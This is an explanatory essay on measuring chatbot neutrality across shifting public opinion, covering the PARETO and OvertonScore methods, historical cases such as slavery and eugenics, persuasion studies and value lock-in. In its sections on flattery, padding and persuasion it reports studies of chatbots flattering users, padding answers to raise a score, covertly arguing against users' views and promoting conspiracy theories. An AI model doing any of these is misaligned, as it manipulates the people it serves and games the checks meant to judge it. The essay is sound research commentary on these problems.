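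Researchers still use left and right to summarise the results. PARETO's finding that default answers lean liberal depends on a list of which side of each issue is liberal. The list counts protection for hate speech as conservative, but in 1977 the American Civil Liberties Union, a group most people associated with liberals, defended the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois.

When opinions change, new surveys are needed because people who switch sides can change their new side's average approval of an answer. A side's size has no direct effect, since its approval is averaged over its own members. Suppose opponents of a vaccine rule increase from 18 in every 100 people to 30. If the original 18 give a balanced answer an approval of 0.50 and the 12 newcomers, who hold milder views, give it 0.70, the opponents' average rises to 0.58 even though the answer is the same. Whether a model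 should follow such shifts is a moral question that surveys can't settle.

The OvertonScore also needs new participants when opinions change, because new viewpoints may appear and old ones disappear. To save money, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings from their written views and their ratings of other answers. The predicted ratings ranked the models much as the human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers then used this method to score GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro without another survey, but it can only test new models against the opinions of the original participants.

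A change in the weight of an issue doesn't affect the result for any single issue. It matters when a tester averages the results across issues, because both PARETO and the OvertonScore count every question equally.

Both methods fail when the set of disputed questions changes, unless someone keeps deciding which questions to include. PARETO's question about police funding resembles poll questions from 2020 and 2021, and a list drawn up in 2015 would probably have left it out. PARETO's list has nothing on tariffs or vaccines. Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped political questions that nearly everyone in a pilot study agreed on. That makes sense for measuring disagreement, but the test would miss any of those questions that later became disputed.

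Stray and colleagues suggest finding disputed issues automatically, for example from surveys in which opinion splits into two camps. This would catch changes sooner, but only on questions that pollsters already ask. It would also bring back the behavioural criterion for open questions and its weaknesses.

The sides can be updated continuously if people keep supplying ratings. On the social network X, users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and X publishes a note if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) analysed about 1.07 million raters, whose sides come from their ratings rather than from a list of parties. It found two lines of division, with frequent raters forming two camps along one and a continuous spread along the other. If a realignment changed who agreed with whom, new ratings would reflect the change.

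### Flattery, vagueness and padding

People may approve of a chatbot because it flatters them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied conversations on subjects such as gun control and abortion. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, they randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their beliefs or one that challenged them. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. A developer who judged a chatbot only by asking its users whether it was fair would therefore favor one that flatters them.

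Maximum equal approval guards against this by having both sides rate the same answer. In PARETO, an answer that argued one side's case got about 0.75 approval from that side but less than 0.50 from the other. But outside a study, each user sees only their own conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models represent fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. Testers should include prompts in which the user has already taken a side. PARETO's charged prompts partly do this, and answers to them got lower approval than answers to neutral ones.

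A model might also win approval from both sides by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measured a policy statement's ambiguity by how much people would disagree about what it permits in particular cases. If a share p of raters think it permits a case, the disagreement in its simplest form is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

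Language models simulated the raters in that study, and the statements were not chatbot answers. A model trained to maximise approval might learn kinds of vagueness that win more of it. Still, PARETO's participants didn't seem to like vague answers. Among those who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 20% complained that it was unclear or incoherent, compared with 10% of those who strongly disliked a default answer.

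A different weakness of the OvertonScore is that adding another view to an answer can raise the score but never lower it. Stray and colleagues point out that longer answers are harder to read, and that including one group's view may reduce another group's approval. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that on a cruder count of views, a model can look more pluralistic by adding views that nobody holds. The incentive to pad answers is a practical concern because developers can already train models for coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), such training brought a small Qwen model's average on one test to 41.3, compared with 23.2 from prompting for several views.

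### Groups too small to count

Under maximum equal approval, a small group has as much influence as a large one if the tester recognises it as a side, and very little otherwise. Suppose nine-tenths of the opponents of a vaccine rule object because they want parents to choose, and one-tenth object on religious grounds. An answer that never mentions religion might get 0.75 from the first group and 0.05 from the second. The average across all opponents would still be 0.68, about the same as the balanced answers got in PARETO.

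Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by proportional representation. If a tester allows k sides in a population of n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people is guaranteed representation. With five sides, a group needs a fifth of the population, so a religious minority of 3% would have no guarantee. Someone also has to choose k. Approval across groups does not by itself ensure this kind of fairness. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), the comments with the most diverse approval did not always pass a similar test of representation.

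The unweighted OvertonScore has the opposite problem, because a single participant can count as a viewpoint. On tariffs, the program found 11 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer represented one of them, which 1.6% of participants held. Since about 60 people answered each question, that was probably one person. On conversion therapy, the same model's answer represented two of 13 viewpoints, a coverage of 0.15, although 82% of participants held those two. Weighting by group size corrects this, but then ignoring a small minority barely lowers a model's score.

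### Factual questions

PARETO covers only questions of values, and its definition could give bad results on questions of fact. Suppose a tester asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the two sides are people who believe they do and people who don't. A correct answer might get 0.80 from one side and 0.20 from the other, while a misleading answer that the matter is uncertain might get 0.50 from both. Both answers could be on the frontier, and the misleading one would count as the neutral answer because its gap is zero.

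Stray and colleagues expect approval from both sides to encourage accuracy, since people object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this yet. The notes on X suggest that the effect depends on the subject. X published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, which raters on both sides recognise, compared with 12.6% of notes about Ukraine and Russia. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the notes, but accurate corrections are probably less likely to be approved by both sides when one side dislikes the conclusion.

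### One country and one year

PARETO's results come from paid American participants in 2026, who were mostly women and younger than the general population. They read single answers of about 150 words, not long conversations. The definition allows more than two sides and could work in a country such as Sweden, which has eight parliamentary parties, but the finding that answers lose little by being balanced might not hold there.

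It might not last in the United States either. If conservatives' reaction to balanced answers on abortion spread to other issues and to liberals, some answer would still have the highest equal approval from both sides. But that approval might be only 0.40, and then neither side would trust a model that gave the most neutral answer available.

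## Should a model follow the middle as it moves?

A model's answer about school vaccine rules might satisfy supporters and opponents equally in 2026 but only one side in 2036. The developer could retrain the model to suit public opinion in 2036, keep the old answer on the grounds that it is right, or have the model describe opinion in both years and let the user decide. There is a good argument for each policy, but there are also historical cases that are hard for each.

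### The case for following present opinion

A company that decides how a chatbot answers disputed questions may be deciding for hundreds of millions of people who never voted for it. In an essay for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Jonathan Stray argues that no designer could define the correct moral stance on every present and future issue in every country. Users also ask about disputes the designer has never considered. Stray's example is which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, a question that models have answered differently in Armenian and Azerbaijani. Stray thinks that, without special knowledge, the best default is equal respect for the people who disagree, and this is the moral basis of maximum equal approval.

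A model that still balanced the opinions of 2026 in 2046 would give weight to the old views of people who had since died or changed their minds, and none to the views of voters who had grown up in the meantime. This argument for following the middle doesn't assume that the public is right. A parliament that passes foolish laws can still have a better claim to make them than a software company does.

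### The case for standards that stay put

Some claims are true, and some practices are wrong, no matter how many people disagree. The measles vaccine did not become less effective when Republicans lost confidence in it. Constitutional rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority dislikes, and in 1943 the US Supreme Court wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". If public opinion turns against a minority, the answers of a model that follows public opinion will too, just when members of that minority most need protection.

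Stray accepts part of this argument and sees nothing wrong with building moral commitments into AI systems. Companies already do this when they train models not to give racist answers or help with crimes.

### The case for giving dates and no verdict

A model could instead report how support for the school requirement changed in each party between 2016 and 2025, and give each side's main reasons. The user would learn that today's middle position is recent and might not last, and the developer would not need to claim the authority to decide which side is right.

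But someone still has to choose which views and years to include. This approach also works better for answering questions than for taking action. If a school board asks an AI agent to draft its vaccine policy, the agent has to choose a rule.

### Slavery in 1850

In 1850 Congress argued mainly about whether slavery could spread to the land the United States had taken from Mexico, and how much the free states had to help slaveholders recover people who had escaped. Hardly any member proposed abolishing slavery in the states that had it. The compromise admitted California as a free state and strengthened the law on returning people who had escaped. A model that followed the midpoint of lawful debate would have recommended something similar, which would have helped send people back into slavery.

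The census that year counted 3.2 million enslaved people, about 14% of the population. None of them could vote, and pollsters probably wouldn't have asked for their opinions. Someone who favours following opinion can reply that such a model followed the wrong public. If enslaved people had counted as one of the sides, a defence of slavery could never have won equal approval. This is a good reply, but it relies on the principle that everyone's opinion counts, which most white Americans then rejected. Following opinion therefore requires at least one moral standard that doesn't come from opinion.

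Constitutional rights would have been a poor standard in 1850. The Constitution required the return of people who escaped from slavery, and abolitionists disagreed about whether it supported slavery overall. Evidence would have helped more. In 1851 a Louisiana doctor, Samuel Cartwright, described running away from slavery as a disease, and a model could have examined that claim and rejected it. But evidence can't show that slavery is wrong without a basic moral claim, such as that nobody may own another person.

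An account that dated each position would have included Vermont's 1777 ban on slavery, Britain's 1833 abolition act, and Senator John C. Calhoun's 1837 speech calling slavery "a positive good". Many earlier defenders had called it a necessary evil. Readers could have seen that the American middle position was neither ancient nor universal. But the model would have left its users, some of them slaveholders, to judge slavery for themselves, and the enslaved people who suffered if those users judged wrongly would have had no say.

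### Eugenics in the 1920s

Eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children, had wide support among educated reformers, including many on the left, in the early twentieth century. In 1927 the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled feeble-minded. Louis Brandeis, one of the best-known progressives in American law, joined the majority. In a 1937 poll by *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of Americans supported sterilising "mental defectives". American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people.

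A model that followed opinion would have endorsed the policy. But a developer in 1927 who wanted a model to follow science and the Constitution instead might well have trained it to give the same answer.

Whether the standard of evidence failed depends on what it means. Many experts supported eugenics, but the research already gave reasons for doubt. In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated how slowly the policy would work against a recessive trait, which appears only in people who inherit a gene for it from both parents. If nobody with the trait has children, the gene's frequency after n generations is

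qₙ = q₀ / (1 + nq₀),

and the share of people with the trait is qₙ². For a trait that affects 1 person in 100, q₀ is 0.1. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. Even on the eugenicists' own assumption that feeble-mindedness was a simple inherited trait, sterilisation would have achieved little in anyone's lifetime.

The Catholic Church opposed sterilisation on moral grounds, and Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent in 1927, was Catholic. A dated account would have included this opposition as well as Punnett's calculation. But it might still have misled readers, because a model trained on the writing of educated reformers could easily have presented the Catholic view as religious resistance to science.

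### Every fixed standard has a date

Someone has to choose any fixed standard at a particular time. The Supreme Court's 1943 statement about rights came in a case where it ruled that schools could not make children salute the flag. Three years earlier, it had ruled 8 to 1 that they could. A model that held to constitutional rights as the Court defined them in 1940 would have been wrong according to the 1943 ruling.

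This objection applies to the other policies too. A developer who decides to follow opinion, or who sets a rule about which historical views to report, is also picking a standard at a particular date. The objection therefore doesn't favor the current midpoint, though it is a reason for developers to publish their standards with dates and keep them open to revision.

Some standards also depend less than others on when they were written. A list of approved conclusions from 1925 would probably have included eugenics, but a rule to check such conclusions against research could have led a careful reader to Punnett. A developer can also revise a standard in response to new arguments or findings without revising it whenever polls change. For factual questions, this seems clearly better than following opinion. For questions of value, a better default is usually to describe the main views and say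 when they were held, with a short list of moral commitments, such as that everyone's interests count, for cases like slavery.

### How much do chatbots change opinions?

A model that follows public opinion may also influence it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts without changing their meaning. The models tended to shift the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. One model, Gemma 3, made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of this may be a general tendency to write more positively rather than a political lean.

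Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how such edits spread through a network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If someone's opinion is x, readers see mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. In the simplest case, everyone starts at x₀ and always gives that first opinion a weight of λ. Opinion then settles at

x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m].

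Suppose public opinion starts at x₀ = 0.4 and the AI's neutral point is ν = 0.6, with m = 0.9 and λ = 0.2. A single edit moves an opinion from 0.40 to 0.42, but the public eventually settles at about 0.46. The gap between the public and the AI's neutral point falls from 0.20 to 0.14. A tester who scored the AI against current opinion would report that it had become less biased, although only the public had moved.

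The size of this effect in practice depends on how much people's views shift when they use AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

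*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found a large effect when a model was told to argue for one side, but no detectable effect when it conversed normally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Most of the effect had gone when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

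| Study | Kind of conversation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | Covert argument over eight weeks | 1 point |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | One openly persuasive conversation | 21 points |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Model told to argue for one side | More than 10 points, compared with normal conversation |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Normal conversation | None detected |
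| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuasive conversation, measured at once | 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same conversations, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points |

The studies use different scales, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that chatbots can be very persuasive when people sit through an argument, but people seldom do that outside experiments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion has worked in the real world as it does in studies.

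Small effects could still matter if they all point the same way. The covert chatbot opposed each user's view, so it pushed the two sides in opposite directions. A popular model with one consistent slant would push everyone in the same direction, on many subjects and for years.

Moral judgments may shift too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9, and then discussed them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. But the chatbot argued for strictness only when the first rating was low, and for leniency when it was high. Unusually low or high ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, which could explain the change. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this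 out, but the study was small and needs repeating.

There is also evidence that a standard of accuracy would limit the harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote the theories. Users probably could not have protected themselves, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

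### Why not train a model to persuade nobody?

Stray's essay rejects the idea of training a model to leave its users' opinions unchanged, but such training might at least stop the feedback. The developer would have many people talk to the model, measure how their voting intentions changed, and adjust the model until the average change was zero.

But this training penalises every change of mind, whatever the reason for it. Stray compares it to penalising a robot for any difference between a room's current state and its original state. The robot would avoid breaking things, but it would also try to stop anyone else from moving the furniture. If a user read a good article and began to doubt a long-held view, the training would push the model to argue the user back into it, just as it would if the article were bad.

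Stray concludes that a shift in opinion isn't in itself evidence of bias, because it matters why people changed their minds. The shift is legitimate if they heard the best arguments on each side and one was stronger, but not if the model left out important facts. Legitimacy is harder to measure than a change in voting intention, since someone has to judge the arguments.

### Value lock-in

A model that prevented its users from changing their minds would cause lock-in on a small scale. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), describe this as one person being "unnaturally kept" with the same preferences. Value lock-in usually refers to a whole society, whose beliefs become so dominant that the alternatives fade away.

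Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a way this could happen without anyone intending it. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes measurements, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false answer whenever

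(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But the result assumes that people never talk to one another or check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, so a billion users would not make lock-in certain.

They then used GPT-4.1-nano to simulate 100 people, each of whom consulted an AI authority with access to everyone's beliefs. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme. Copies of one language model may agree more readily than people do, so the simulation is weak evidence about a real public.

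Qiu and colleagues draw their real-world evidence from 837,989 conversations in WildChat. When new versions of GPT replaced old ones, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures indicated less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain what caused the drops.

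AI could also divide opinion. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that Republicans are more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. Each model followed the middle of its own audience, and the paired models gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model.

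In a smaller test, pooling the feedback from both audiences reduced the difference from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. But if every model learns from the same pool, the result is closer to the single shared loop in the lock-in model. A developer who follows opinion therefore has to guard against both this difference and lock-in, and reducing one may worsen the other.

### Training a model for moral progress

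In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that models should learn how moral views improve, so that they don't entrench present mistakes. Their main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 versions of Llama 3, a small and a large one for each of nine centuries. They use these models to stand in for the people of each period, and score the models' values on 19 dimensions with a questionnaire.

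The framework's three tasks for an AI are to keep up with values as they change, to predict later values, and to interact with the simulated people in a way that helps them progress. Qiu and colleagues compared retraining the AI on each century's current values with training it on a projection of the recent trend. They tried each approach with two common forms of preference training, RLHF and DPO. The table shows the best score for retraining on current values and for a straight-line projection. Higher scores are better.

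| Task | RLHF, current values | RLHF, projected values | DPO, current values | DPO, projected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up with values | 4.28 | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.68 |
| Predict later values | 23.25 | 29.49 | 31.68 | 30.07 |
| Help people to progress | 38.65 | Failed | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Neither approach is clearly better, and Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. They also report that nearly all the texts are in English and that the historical models have limited ability to reflect how values changed. One likely reason for this limited ability is that each began as a modern Llama model instead of being trained only on old text.

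A deeper problem is how the framework measures progress. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral change, but the second and third tasks give higher scores for values closer to those of later centuries. This gives the right result for abolition. But with steps of a decade instead of a century, an AI in 1890 that predicted the growing support for eugenics would have scored well for several decades. To know that abolition was progress and eugenics was not, the AI would have had to assess the arguments for each, which people could already do for abolition in 1850 and for eugenics in 1927.
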